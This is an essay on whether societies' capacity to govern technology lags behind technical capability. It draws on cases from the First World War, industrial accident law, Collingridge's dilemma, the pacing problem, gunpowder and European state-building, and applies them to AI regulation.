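# Technical Capability and the Political Capacity to Govern It, from Gunpowder to Artificial Intelligence

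## The claim that technology outruns government

People have long argued that societies learn to do powerful new things faster than they learn to govern them, so the danger grows with the tools. Many who make this argument add that good government helps people to invent, but that inventions do not produce good government. Writers have applied the argument to gunpowder, nuclear weapons and the internet, and now to artificial intelligence. Sociologists know part of it as cultural lag, William Ogburn's 1922 term for the delay between a material change and the adjustment of law and custom to it.

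Europe in 1914 illustrates the claim, as Eugene Scherbakov describes in *What the First World War Can Teach Us about Misjudging Tech* (2020), an essay for the foundation Carnegie Corporation of New York. Railways remade the continent's economies over the 19th century, and its monarchies saw the change as proof of their own greatness. German strategists planned to use the trains to rush troops west, defeat France, and then turn on Russia. The attack failed at the river Marne. Machine guns, which German strategy had largely failed to consider, drove the armies into trenches, and the generals then turned to chlorine gas, a new product of the chemical industry. The planned quick campaign became a four-year war that destroyed the empires that had entered it so confidently. Scherbakov blames technical and social change that outstripped "political capacity and imagination", and sees a parallel in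 today's military satellites, which may tempt planners to strike first much as the railways did.

The rulers of 1914 in fact understood trains very well. The historian Paul Ham, in *War by train timetable*, points out that they had expected the war, rehearsed it and planned it in detail, but failed to foresee a world war lasting four years. (Scherbakov puts the deaths at 40 million, but Ham's figure of some 40 million dead and maimed together is closer to the usual count.) Britain, which had an elected parliament, and France, a republic, misjudged the machines as well as the doomed monarchies. An article in History News Network describes how British and French commanders underestimated the new weapons before 1914 and then put too much faith in them. On the Somme the British trusted a long artillery barrage to wipe out the German defenders, and lost nearly 20,000 dead on the first day. The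 example therefore doesn't show that only backward monarchies mishandled modern weapons. It supports the narrower lesson that governments of several kinds owned machines whose combined effect they did not understand until they fought with them.

### Political capacity and its four abilities

Technical capability means what people can do with the tools and knowledge they have, whether or not anyone regulates it. Political capacity means a society's ability to govern a technology, and it divides into four abilities:

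- To know what the technology does. The commanders of 1914 lacked this, and a modern regulator can lack it too. Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, point out that a regulator can order a company to make its system transparent and still have no way to tell whether the company has done so.
- To decide in time. In 1914, Ham writes, the first army at the front would supposedly win the war. A doctrine like that punishes any government that stops to think.
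- To enforce the decision. Some states, many of them in the Global South, hold formal authority over digital systems that run on infrastructure they do not control.
- To restrain those who hold power, the government included.

The first three abilities make up state capacity, a term political scientists often use more broadly to include the power to tax. The fourth is political virtue, which means that people with power use it with restraint and for the common good, whether because of their character, the law or constitutional checks. James Madison put state capacity first in *Federalist 51*, a 1788 essay defending the proposed US Constitution. He wrote that one must "first enable the government to controul the governed" and then oblige it to control itself. To make the government control itself, he relied first on elections and then on officials whose ambitions would check one another, rather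 than on good character.

A country can have the first three abilities without the fourth, restraint. In *What Is Governance?* (2012), an article for The American Interest, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama leaves democracy and the rule of law out of his definition of governance because Singapore is far better governed than Zimbabwe, though neither is democratic. Engin and colleagues separate a state's ability from its legitimacy, meaning the basis on which people can justify authority and hold it to account. They call ability alone "authoritarian efficiency". Legitimacy in their sense is broader than restraint, since it also covers who gave the government its mandate, but their warning also applies to ability without restraint.

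Even the parts of state capacity can develop separately, since a parliament may start legislating earlier but neglect enforcement. *Dynamics of Socio-Institutional Asynchrony in Generative AI* (2026) turns Ogburn's cultural lag into a mathematical model that treats earlier legislation and better enforcement as separate interventions.

Technology can also directly affect the fourth ability, which the idea of a race between inventors and lawmakers leaves out. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a paper on AI systems that help to build more capable successors, raises the possibility that very fast change would temporarily give political elites much more power, which they could use to capture institutions. Such a government might be quick, well informed and widely obeyed. It would then have caught up with the technology by the first three measures, but its citizens would be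 in more danger than before.

### The level gap and the speed gap

People who say that technology is "ahead" of government may mean either of two things. The level gap is the distance, at one moment, between what a technology can do and what institutions can govern. The speed gap is the difference between how fast the technology changes and how fast the institutions do. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, write the relation down for AI, and it works for any technology. Let $C(t)$ be technical capability at time $t$ and $P(t)$ political capacity. Then

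$$G(t) = C(t) - P(t)$$

is the level gap, and its rate of change,

$$\frac{dG}{dt} = \frac{dC}{dt} - \frac{dP}{dt},$$

is the speed gap.

The difference in speed between technology and government doesn't determine whether government is adequate. Suppose that, on a common scale, capability stands at 10 and political capacity at 15, and that capability gains two points a year and political capacity one. Institutions remain adequate for five years even though capability is growing faster. Now suppose capability stands at 20, political capacity at 10, and neither changes. The speed gap is zero, but society is exposed the whole time. Sienicki and Sienicki make the same general point, that safeguards may have margin to spare while a gap widens and that a gap that never changes may already be unsafe.

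They admit that no such common scale exists. Neither quantity has an agreed measure, so $G$ remains shorthand until someone defines comparable units for a particular case. Combining four abilities into a single $P$ also hides important differences between them, because excellent enforcement does not make up for not understanding what is being regulated.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a clear example of a speed gap. The best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation usually takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. Some current rules apply to AI models trained with more than a certain amount of computing. Developers have meanwhile found that they can improve a model by using more computing when it answers questions, which may weaken any threshold that counts only training. This is good evidence that lawmakers are slower than developers,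 but it does not show whether any given model is already beyond a government's control, which is a question about the level gap.

### The argument in premises

With these terms the argument has four premises:

1. Technical capability grows faster than institutions adapt.
2. Safe use of a technology needs political capacity to match its capability.
3. Good government helps to produce technical progress.
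4. Technical progress does not by itself produce good government.

The conclusion is that the gap between capability and political capacity widens unless something else closes it.

If Premise 1 holds over the long run, it is enough on its own to show that the gap widens. Legal scholars call the mismatch between technology and law the pacing problem. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) pairs it with the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easy to control early on, when its effects are unknown, and hard to control later, when its effects are clear.

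Premise 2, that a widening gap is dangerous, is too broad. Better bicycles, for example, do not require a stronger state. The premise is plausible for technologies whose misuse or failure can badly hurt people who never accepted the risk, so the argument should cover only those.

Premise 4 rules out the easy solution that inventions themselves will teach or force governments to do better. Rousseau thought progress in the arts and sciences corrupted people, while Hume thought it improved both their manners and their governments. Only a view like Hume's challenges the premise. Because of the words "by itself", the premise allows that printing, say, helped some governments to improve, but denies that anyone can count on this happening without separate political effort.

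The conclusion does not strictly need premise 3, yet premise 3 changes how the gap behaves. A very simple model brings this out. Suppose the speed of invention is proportional to the quality of government,

$$\frac{dC}{dt} = aP,$$

where $a$ is a positive constant, and suppose, following premise 4, that $P$ does not respond to $C$.

Suppose first that government is steady, with $P$ fixed at $P_0$. Capability then grows by $aP_0$ a year, and the gap widens by the same amount. A better-governed society starts with more margin, but its gap grows faster because, in this model, better government speeds up the growth of capability.

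Now let government decay at a rate $k$, so that $P = P_0e^{-kt}$. Invention slows down with it, and capability levels off at $C_0 + aP_0/k$, where $C_0$ is the starting level. The speed gap becomes

$$\frac{dG}{dt} = (a+k)P_0e^{-kt}.$$

At first the gap widens faster than it would under steady government, because political capacity is itself falling. Later it widens more slowly, and the rate falls toward zero. The gap never closes but settles near $C_0 + aP_0/k$, because people who lose the ability to govern usually still know how to make weapons.

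So premise 3 both explains the gap and limits it, and anyone who accepts the premise has to reject the idea that technology can keep pulling ahead forever while government decays. How reassuring this is depends on whether the limit works in practice, and there are two reasons to doubt that it does. The first is diffusion, the spread of a technology into actual use. A badly governed state can buy or copy what better-governed countries invent, so its decay slows its own research but does little to its arsenal. The second is that if AI systems came to build more capable successors with little human work, invention might depend less on well-run universities, courts and public budgets. Then $a$ would no longer be constant, and bad government would slow invention less than it used to.

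### Bacon's confidence

In aphorism 129 of the first book of *Novum Organum* (1620), the English philosopher and statesman Francis Bacon compares technical and political progress and is cheerful about what he sees. He ranks inventors above founders of cities, lawgivers and liberators, agreeing with the ancients, who gave inventors divine honors and statesmen only heroic ones. He argues that a discovery can benefit all of humankind for good, while a political benefit reaches one place and lasts a few ages. Political reform, he adds, seldom comes without violence and confusion. His examples of discoveries are printing, gunpowder and the compass. (Some translations have "magnet", but the Latin means the sailor's needle.) They had changed literature, war and navigation so thoroughly that "no empire, no sect, no star" seemed to have had more influence on human affairs.

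Bacon's claim is close to premise 1 but not quite the same. He compares how widely the benefits of discovery and reform spread and how long they last, not how fast each grows. But if discoveries accumulate everywhere while reforms stay local and fade, a gap will eventually open between them.

Bacon anticipates the objection that people will put the arts to wicked use, and answers that the same is true of every earthly good, including courage, strength, wealth and even light. If humankind recovers its right over nature, he says, "sound reason and true religion" will govern how people use the power. He thus accepts that power needs governing, but relies entirely on the fourth ability, in the form of character and faith, to do it. He names no institution for the task. He comes closest in aphorism 127, where he says his inductive method should serve ethics and politics as well as natural science,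 which might at least help rulers to know more.

Bacon writes that discoveries confer their benefits without causing harm or sorrow to anyone, but he weakens this claim a few lines later by including gunpowder in his own list of discoveries.

### Runciman's worry

David Runciman, a professor of politics at Cambridge, gives an anxious modern version of this claim in *Politics* (2014). He asks what is left for politics to do in a global technological revolution, when even China and the United States seem to be at the mercy of the market, the internet and the environment. He writes that technology usually leads and politics tries to catch up, but he also insists that only politicians can control technology.

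Runciman argues that politics largely made the technology possible. According to *States of power*, a review of the book in The Irish Times, he holds that many of the great advances of recent decades would not have come from entrepreneurs and markets alone, and that state spending on education, infrastructure and military hardware played a large part in the digital revolution. This gives premise 3 a concrete mechanism, but it supports a slightly different premise from the one the argument uses. A big defense budget is a sign that a state is rich and determined, not necessarily that it is well governed.

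For premise 4, the useful part of the book is its opening comparison of Denmark and Syria. Runciman writes that Danes are no kinder or cleverer than Syrians and have fewer natural advantages. Five hundred years ago Denmark was itself poor, violent and torn by religious conflict. It changed because people built institutions that let them live together in peace, and good politics was both a cause and a consequence of that change. The right climate, culture and economy do not guarantee democracy, because institutions depend on choices and people can always choose badly. Runciman does not include technology among these conditions, but his reasoning clearly applies to it too.

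Two years later, in *New Times* (2016), an essay for the New Statesman, Runciman went further and argued that digital technology weakens the state from two sides. Individuals grow used to managing their own choices and find government slow and unresponsive, while global networks, including Facebook and international finance, gather power that states "have no idea how to control". If he is right, premise 4 is too mild, because technical progress widens the gap by lowering political capacity as well as raising technical capability. He still concluded that winning state power was the best way to fight back.

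One of Runciman's own examples counts against the stronger claim. In a 2023 conversation with the journalist Helen Lewis about *The Handover*, his book on states, corporations and AI, he recalled Facebook's plan for a private currency, Libra, which the US Treasury killed at once (*Lewis-Runciman transcript*). He noted that the largest technology companies still have neither an army nor a currency. A state can apparently act very fast when it cares enough about a threat, which suggests that at least part of the gap is a matter of priorities.

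By then Runciman's concern had moved from speed to restraint. He describes states and corporations as machines because they outlive people, run on impersonal rules, and carry out decisions on a scale that no individual could manage. He points out that Thomas Hobbes compared the state to an automaton at the start of *Leviathan* in 1651. These machines have made people richer and safer, and they have also fought the worst wars in history. Runciman expects that if nuclear war, a man-made disease, climate change or AI ends in catastrophe, the reason will be that people lost control of their political and economic machines. This is a problem for the numbered premises, which treat technology and government as separate things. If the state is a machine that people invented, then some inventions are improvements in government, and premise 4 can only be about inventions that are not.

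## Why institutions may change more slowly than technology

Premise 1 is that technical capability grows faster than institutions adapt. The causes of the delay matter because they call for different responses, and some have little to do with speed. William Ogburn blamed laws and customs that outlive the conditions they suited. Samuel Huntington blamed the time it takes to build political organizations. David Collingridge argued that by the time people understand a technology's effects, it has become hard to control. Gary Marchant blames the procedures of modern lawmaking.

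### Ogburn's half-century lag

The American sociologist William Fielding Ogburn distinguished a society's material culture (its tools, machines and buildings) from its "adaptive culture", the laws, customs and organizations through which people live with them. According to *William Fielding Ogburn*, a memorial essay from the Society for the History of Technology, he saw most social problems as symptoms of cultural lag, the delay before adaptive culture catches up with material culture. People eventually adjust, but if inventions keep coming, new lags open as old ones close.

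He tested the idea on industrial accidents in the United States. When Americans worked with hand tools on farms and in small shops, accidents were few and master and servant knew each other. The old law of negligence worked tolerably well under those conditions: a court looked for whoever was at fault and made him pay. Machine industry multiplied the accidents, and the courts gave employers three defenses against an injured worker who sued:

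- the worker had accepted the ordinary risks of the job by taking it;
- the worker's own carelessness had contributed to the injury;
- a fellow employee had caused it.

An employer needed only one of these defenses to win. In New York, even after the state had reformed its liability law, insurers in the first decade of the 20th century paid out on about one in eight reported injuries. Under workers' compensation laws, injured workers received payment almost automatically, according to the nature of the injury and regardless of fault.

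Ogburn then dated both changes. No state had a compensation law in force before 1910, and by January 1922 all but six of the 48 had one, so he put the adjustment at about 1915. The start of the lag was harder to date because nobody had counted early accidents. He applied a recent death rate of about one per thousand a year to the 3.5 million men in industrial work in 1870 and got 3,500 deaths for that year. He thought that was ample reason for a compensation law, and he dated the need for one to between 1850 and 1870, which made the lag about half a century. If the death rate was constant, some 300,000 men died in industrial accidents between 1870 and 1910.

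*Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, a history of the idea, reports that critics attacked cultural lag as subjective. Ogburn's starting date for the lag shows why, because he chose it by judging when the country ought to have had a law. A mill owner in 1870 would have picked a later date or none at all.

His own evidence also raises doubts about the cause. Germany and Austria passed compensation laws in the 1880s, and Britain, France, Italy and several others followed in the 1890s. Their factories ran on much the same machines, so the speed of technology can't explain why the United States took so much longer. American judges adapted the law to industry almost at once, but in employers' favor. The first American case on the fellow-employee defense came in 1841, when the country had only about 3,000 miles of railroad. Adapting the law in favor of injured workers took another seventy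 years, partly because courts struck down early compensation laws in Maryland, Montana and New York. A good part of this lag seems to have been a fight over who should pay, which slower technological change would not have settled. Yet once state laws began to survive in court, they spread through most of the country in about ten years.

### Huntington's political gap

Samuel Huntington, an American political scientist, found a similar delay in the building of governments. *Political Order in Changing Societies* (Huntington, 1968) describes the primary problem of politics as "the lag in the development of political institutions behind social and economic change". Huntington argued that growth could make a country harder to govern, while many American scholars and officials of the 1950s had expected poor countries to become richer, better educated and better governed together. Francis Fukuyama,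 writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2011), calls this expectation "the sunny view that all good things went together". In Huntington's account, cities, schools, factories and newspapers weaken traditional rulers and bring people into politics with new demands. The parties, courts and civil services that could handle those demands take much longer to build. When participation grows faster than organization, people riot, officers stage coups and guerrillas take up arms.

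The US Department of Defense counted 34 military conflicts under way in 1958 and 57 in 1965. Wealth did not guarantee stability. Argentina and Venezuela had perhaps ten times India's income per head, but India was the stable one.

The figures fit the theory, but decolonization may also help explain them. Europe's colonial empires were dissolving in the same years, and the new states had to build governments from very little, however fast their cities grew. In a foreword to a later edition, Fukuyama notes that there was far more political disorder from 1945 to 1968 than from 1968 to 2006, partly because many countries, especially in East Asia, had succeeded in building institutions. That suggests the transition is difficult for a few decades, which is a weaker claim than that the gap keeps widening.

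Huntington also meant something narrower than political capacity. He ranked the Soviet Union with the United States and Britain because in all three "the government governs". This standard measures a government's ability to decide and enforce, but not its restraint. The Soviet state fell 23 years after his book came out. Fukuyama attributes the collapse to a lack of belief in the state's legitimacy among its people, including many who had risen to the top of the Communist Party.

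### Collingridge's dilemma

Collingridge, a British historian of science, explained in a 1980 book on the social control of technology why even a quick government would struggle.

When a technology exists only in a few prototypes, regulators lack the information to predict its effects, which depend on how many people will use it, what for, and what others will build on it. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, adds that the technology is still changing, so its harms become visible only after it has spread and become part of economic and social life. The foreword to Marchant, Allenby and Herkert's *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011) gives the example of the computer networks that the US military paid for in the 1960s. Nobody at the time could have told a regulator that a quarter of humanity would be using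 the internet fifty years later. Collingridge describes such choices as decisions under ignorance, because regulators can't list the possible outcomes, let alone estimate their odds.

A technology then becomes entrenched as other technologies, businesses and habits grow up around it, so changing it means changing them as well. A city that has put its homes, shops and offices a long drive apart can't restrict cars without rebuilding much of itself. Collingridge wrote, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time people see the need, change is slow and expensive.

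The dilemma is hard to escape because widespread use of a technology both produces evidence of its effects and entrenches it. Reforming parliamentary procedure would not remove this part of the delay, since even a legislature that could pass a well-drafted law overnight would have to choose between acting before the evidence is available and acting after the technology is entrenched.

Collingridge's remedy was to keep decisions correctable. A decision is easy to correct if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, the mistake does little damage in the meantime, and they can undo that damage quickly. On this view, planners choosing between technologies should give weight to how easily society could back out of each. Small units that take a year to build would usually be a better choice than a giant plant that takes fifteen, even if the plant promised somewhat cheaper output. Genus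 and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, stress the political side of this remedy. In their reading, he wanted to give society more say over technology and the established interests behind it less.

Keeping technology correctable can mean giving up some of its benefits, since much of the benefit of a railway gauge or an internet protocol comes from everyone being locked into it. This approach also doesn't work where mistakes are permanent, because nobody can recall a self-replicating organism after its release or a weapon design after publication. In such cases, Collingridge's criterion implies only that people should avoid the decision, or make it very late and very carefully. Discovering mistakes quickly also requires someone competent to look for them, so correctability depends on the first of the four abilities, knowing what the technology does.

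### Marchant's pacing problem and the causes of slow law

Marchant and colleagues go further than Ogburn. Marchant argues that technology is speeding up while the legal system is slowing down, which leaves some problems under outdated rules and others under no rules at all. As evidence that technology is speeding up, he cites Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, and similar exponential growth in DNA sequencing and in the sharpness of brain scans. He also argues that legislatures, agencies and courts have all become slower in recent decades, and that lawmakers still write laws as if conditions won't change. The US Congress, for example, tied its clean-up requirements for ground-level ozone, a component of smog, to a particular ozone standard. The same statute orders the Environmental Protection Agency to revise that standard periodically, and after a revision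 it would be absurd to enforce the requirements as written. Congress could have foreseen this problem from the statute itself, without predicting any new technology.

Marchant also thinks regulators consider too few questions. In ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018), he says that they have traditionally checked whether a product is safe and works, while new technologies raise questions of privacy, autonomy and human enhancement. A regulator that makes only those checks might work fast and still miss these questions.

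The slowness itself has several ordinary causes:

- Veto points are the places where someone can stop a proposal. A US bill normally has to get through committees, both houses of Congress and the president, and then survive in court, which the first compensation laws did not.
- Consultation takes time. A US agency usually publishes a draft rule, collects comments and answers them before the rule becomes final. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, describes how such requirements have piled up until agencies avoid making rules and issue informal guidance instead. Lawyers call this ossification.
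- Litigation can send a finished rule back to the agency, in some cases more than once.
- Expertise is scarce. Currie, Schlagwein and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking technology regulation in the age of AI risks*, point out that many regulators lack the skills to audit an opaque AI model or to assess the risks it poses to a whole system.

American agencies can adopt a rule quickly when nobody objects to it, which shows how much of the delay comes from disagreement. In direct final rulemaking, an agency announces a rule and adopts it shortly afterwards without the usual round of comments, but a single objection forces the agency to withdraw it. A rule on a powerful new technology is unlikely to avoid objections.

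Most of these obstacles exist for a reason. Public comments tell officials things they did not know, and courts stop them from acting arbitrarily. Veto points serve the aim Madison set out in *Federalist 51*, of obliging a government to control itself. Political virtue therefore accounts for some of the delay in state capacity, and a country could close part of the speed gap by giving up restraint. Scarce expertise has no such benefit, which makes it the most attractive cause to address.

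### A model of the delay

The writer Larry Downes put the pacing problem in one line, which Adam Thierer, a policy analyst and a critic of early regulation, quotes in a 2018 essay for the blog Technology Liberation Front: "technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally". A little arithmetic shows what this implies. Suppose a capability doubles every $D$ months, so that

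$$C(t) = C_0 \, 2^{t/D},$$

and suppose that a government needs $L$ months to make a rule, counted from the day officials settle on a description of the technology to the day the rule takes effect. By then capability has grown by a factor of

$$\frac{C(L)}{C_0} = 2^{L/D}.$$

| Doubling time | Growth while officials write a rule for 5 years | Growth while officials write a rule for 2.5 years |
|---|---|---|
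| 20 years | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 2 years | 5.7 times | 2.4 times |
| 6 months | 1,024 times | 32 times |

If a technology's capability doubles every 20 years, a rule still more or less describes the technology in use by the time officials finish it, and hurrying them gains almost nothing. If it doubles every two years, roughly the traditional pace of Moore's Law, the description is clearly out of date. If it doubles every six months, the rule describes a different technology from the one in use.

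Halving the time it takes to make a rule reduces the growth factor to its square root. For the fastest technology, the factor falls from 1,024 to 32, which is a large improvement but still leaves the rule far behind. The factor depends only on the ratio of $L$ to $D$, so a government that wants to stay within one doubling of a technology that doubles every six months has to finish its rules within six months.

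Rules also become outdated after they take effect. If a rule stays in force for $R$ months, then by the time it ends, capability has grown by a factor of $2^{(L+R)/D}$ since officials described it. If a rule takes five years to write and lasts another five, and the technology's capability doubles every two years, the technology will be 32 times as capable when the rule ends as it was when officials described it.

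We can conclude less from the model than it seems, mainly because capability isn't the same as harm. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip doesn't make it twice as dangerous. Danger may level off for some technologies while capability keeps rising, and for others it may jump when capability crosses a threshold, so the number of doublings is a poor guide to how much harm a delay causes.

The model also assumes that every rule describes technology in terms that can become outdated. This is true of a limit on the computing used to train an AI model, but a ban on fraud doesn't need rewriting each time computers get faster. The people who enforce a general rule like this still need up-to-date knowledge, because an inspector who can't recognize a new kind of fraud can't prosecute it.

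Steady doubling is also predictable. Lawmakers who expect a technology to become 30 times as capable could write the law for that future or schedule revisions. The ozone statute is a discouraging example, because Congress failed to allow for a change it had itself ordered. But the cause was bad drafting, which lawmakers can avoid, and not exponential growth.

### Three defenses of slow law

#### General law already covers most new tools

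Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, objects to the picture of a race between law and technology, because it treats each of them as a thing at a measurable stage of progress. She asks instead when a new technology really calls for legal change, and finds four situations:

- People may want a special law to ban, restrict or encourage the new activity, as they did with railroads.
- Nobody may be sure how an old rule applies. Lawyers once wondered whether data in a computer could count as writing for the purposes of a will.
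- An old rule may catch too much or too little, because its authors did not have the technology in mind.
- A rule may rest on a premise that is no longer true.

Most inventions create none of these problems. The electric can opener, her example, saved time and required no change to the law. For the rest, existing law on fraud, negligence and defective products is often enough. Fraud law, for instance, also covers swindles carried out by email.

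That is correct for most technologies, so premise 1 should be narrowed. But an old law can cover a new harm on paper and fail in practice. Negligence law applied to every factory accident in 1900, yet few injured workers got substantial damages from it. Judges had developed that law to handle rare accidents with one identifiable culprit, so it fits Bennett Moses's category of laws based on a premise that is no longer true. General law also tends to act after the harm. It requires a victim who can prove who did what and a defendant who can pay, so it protects poorly against a disaster that could kill thousands or bankrupt whoever caused it.

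Currie and colleagues make a similar reply about AI to the judge Frank Easterbrook, who argued in 1996 that the internet no more needed its own body of law than horses do. They write that AI systems can be opaque and can change after release, so rules for static products fit them badly. But one of their examples supports Easterbrook's side. Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT over privacy concerns within months of its release by OpenAI in late 2022, and the fastest tool available was a general data protection law older than the product.

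Bennett Moses doesn't think broad wording is enough, though, because she expects even technology-neutral statutes to go wrong as technology changes. She looks to agencies, courts and law reform bodies to keep the system working, so her position still depends on institutions that can learn.

#### Slow law prevents bad early rules

Thierer accepts that technology outpaces law but is much less worried about it. He complains that scholars who want to control technologies early rarely offer a detailed plan, and that the plans they do offer target hypothetical harms. He thinks people and institutions keep adapting to new tools and "muddle through", as they have many times before. If early knowledge is as poor as Collingridge says, delay may keep a country from locking a mistaken guess into law.

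Thierer reads Collingridge as implicitly recommending early control. That doesn't fit well with Collingridge's remedy of keeping mistakes easy to correct, which is closer to muddling through than Thierer allows. But Collingridge also asked what muddling through requires. It works when people can spot errors quickly and reverse them, as with most consumer software. It works badly when the harm is irreversible, or when waiting lets a technology become too entrenched to change.

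The United States took about half a century to muddle through to a response to factory accidents. Ogburn thought that earlier compensation laws would have prevented many accidents, because employers who had to pay for injuries started safety campaigns. In one large group of iron and steel plants, the accident rate fell by about half after 1912, although he noted that the new laws were not the only cause.

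#### Hasty law is the larger danger

Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, goes further than Thierer and argues that the future needs protection from the law. He sees a recurring cycle in which people marvel at a new technology, then fear it, then regulate it, from the printing press to comic books and video games. Legislators lack the detailed, local knowledge that good rules need, and organized companies influence the drafting more than the scattered public does, so a rule can favor the firms it targets. When Mississippi ordered social media platforms to verify their users' ages, the small network Bluesky left the state and Mastodon said it lacked the means to comply. Ossification then makes a bad rule hard to remove. Dickinson would rather let judges extend general principles case by case, and keep new legislation "rare, modest, and general".

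His point about ossification is the strongest, and supporters of early regulation often neglect it. If institutions are slow to change, they will also be slow to correct their own mistakes, so premise 1 is a reason to avoid hasty rules as well as late ones.

His historical cases are less convincing as a general guide. Many are scares about media, such as novels, radio and video games, where critics feared for the morals of people who had chosen to read, listen or play. These cases offer little evidence about the dangerous technologies in premise 2. The kind of patient, judge-made law that Dickinson recommends produced the fellow-employee defense and kept it for decades. Case-by-case judging entrenches mistakes too, and organized interests benefit from delay at least as often as from haste.

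The choice between early and late rules should depend on how much harm each kind of mistake would do and how long it would take to fix. For a dangerous pathogen, a clumsy early restriction would hold back some research, while a late one could allow deaths that no later rule can undo. For an age check on a small social network, the comparison may well favor Dickinson's position. Expiry dates should make early rules easier to correct, but Marchant and colleagues warn that legislators often renew expiring laws without carefully reconsidering whether they worked.

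## Gunpowder and the growth of the European state

Cultural lag describes institutions that change more slowly than technology, but gunpowder is the best-known case of a technology that may have driven institutional change. In 1500 most European rulers had limited powers to tax, hired mercenaries and had no professional bureaucracy. By 1800 the strongest governments taxed whole populations and kept permanent armies and navies. If cannon and muskets caused this change, then premise 4, that technical progress does not by itself produce good government, is partly wrong about state capacity. Whether they also led rulers to use that power with restraint is a separate question.

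### From cannon to tax collectors

Medieval city walls were tall and thin because they were built to keep out soldiers and catapult missiles, and extra height protected better than extra thickness. The walls worked well, and *Conflict Technology as a Catalyst of State Formation* (Mangini and Petroff, 2022) points out that most cities that fell in this period fell to revolts inside them. Cannon ended this security within about 75 years. The French king Charles VII used them in the 1430s and 1440s to retake towns from the English, and in 1453 the Ottomans broke the walls of Constantinople with the help of a giant gun.

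Around 1525 Italian engineers settled on a fortress design called the *trace italienne*. Its low, thick walls of earth and brick absorbed cannon shot, and their angled edges gave the defenders a clear field of fire. Attackers now had to surround a city and starve it, which could take many months. The new walls were also very expensive. Siena finished its fortifications in 1553, before Florence's army arrived, but had spent so much on them that it could not pay enough mercenaries to man them, and it soon surrendered.

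Armies also became more expensive. Soldiers with firearms needed training, so governments began to house, drill and pay them all year round. The cost of navies also rose after 1650, and even a small English warship of the 18th century cost more than the capital of the largest industrial companies. Rulers regularly spent 80 percent or more of their budgets on war. Income from their own estates no longer covered this spending, so they had to levy taxes, which required officials.

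Cities had shared costs through alliances before, but Mangini and Petroff argue that alliances broke down because a city in the interior gained from a border fortress whether or not it helped pay for it. The Hanseatic League, a federation of trading cities, won territory from Denmark in the late 1300s and later gave it up because its members could not agree on who should pay to defend it. A central government could make everyone contribute.

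Their data on more than 6,000 European cities fit this account. Before gunpowder mattered, cities were more likely to build walls if they had limestone nearby, and the strongest defenses were spread fairly evenly across each territory. The later, artillery-proof walls clustered near borders, and distance to limestone no longer predicted which cities built them. The limestone result is the better evidence that someone other than the city was paying. The border pattern alone proves little, since border cities had the most to fear and might have built the walls anyway.

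### Why war strengthened England and weakened Poland

Every European power had access to cannon, yet their governments developed very differently. *State Capacity and Military Conflict* (Gennaioli and Voth, 2015) compares states by tax pressure, the yearly tax revenue per person measured in days of an urban worker's wages. In England it rose from 1.5 days in 1500 to 15.5 in 1780, while in the Ottoman Empire it fell from 1.7 to 1.5. Poland's total revenue was half of England's in 1500 and 5 percent of it in 1780. By 1795 Russia, Prussia and Austria had divided all of Poland among themselves.

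To find out when money began to decide wars, two economists coded the results of 374 European battles between 1500 and 1800. Before 1650 the richer side won less than half the time, and a larger revenue advantage did not improve its chances. After 1650 the richer side won more often than it lost, and its chances rose with its revenue advantage. The turning point is less certain than the number of battles suggests. The regressions that also account for population use at most 257 battles, only 38 of them from before 1650. The estimated effect of money is more than a third larger in the later period, but the estimates are too imprecise to show whether the effect really grew.

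Their explanation for the divergence starts from the nobles, towns and regional assemblies that collected taxes locally and kept the proceeds. A ruler who wanted that revenue had to buy them off or crush them, which cost much more in a divided country than in a cohesive one. The threat of war gave him a reason to try, because extra revenue improved his chances of winning and seizing the enemy's taxes. But war also used up revenue, and if he lost, the enemy would take what he had gained.

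In a simplified version of their model, a ruler raises revenue of

$$R = R_0\,\frac{1-\tfrac{3}{4}\theta}{1-\lambda\theta R_0},$$

where $R_0$ is the revenue he would raise in a world without war, $\theta$ is the probability of war, and $\lambda$ measures how much money helps to win it. The numerator captures what a ruler expects to lose through war, and the denominator his reward for outspending the enemy. Suppose the chance of war is one half, and that $R_0$ is 1 in a cohesive country and 0.83 in a more divided one. The threat of war then changes their revenues as follows:

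| How much money helps to win ($\lambda$) | Cohesive country | Divided country |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −17% | −21% |
| 0.8 | +4% | −6% |
| 1.0 | +25% | +7% |

When money hardly helps a state win, war weakens both sides, which may be why centuries of medieval fighting did so little to build up government. In the middle row, the cohesive state grows and the divided one shrinks. When money matters a great deal, both grow, though the cohesive one grows faster. Gennaioli and Voth add that a divided country that also fights less effectively may keep cutting its revenue as money becomes more important, because its poor chance of winning no longer justifies a struggle with its own nobles.

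The record roughly fits this argument. Before 1650, tax pressure did not fall in any of the cohesive states from one half-century to the next, and afterwards it fell in about one in eight. Among divided states, the share where it fell rose from one in eight to one in three. These proportions are based on only 17 states, so different results in a few of them could change the proportions.

Poland's assembly of nobles, the *sejm*, required unanimity, which blocked attempts at reform. The rule gave every member a veto, an extreme form of the veto points that slow modern regulation. Poland's king was among the most constrained in Europe, and the country lacked the capacity to defend itself. Madison's advice to put state capacity first would have suited Poland.

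### Critics of the military revolution

The historian Michael Roberts used the term "military revolution" for changes he dated between 1560 and 1660. In his account, firearms replaced pikes, armies grew, planning and supply became more elaborate, and war placed a greater burden on society. Geoffrey Parker later stressed new fortresses and competition between states. Critics have disputed the thesis's dates, its direction of causation, and how far it applies beyond Europe.

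Clifford Rogers prefers to describe several smaller revolutions, in infantry, artillery and administration, which sometimes worked against each other. The dates support this view. Cannon could beat city walls by the middle of the 15th century, the new fortresses appeared around 1525, and money seems to have decided battles only after 1650. Because the process took two centuries, governments had far more time to adapt than lawmakers have with a fast-moving technology.

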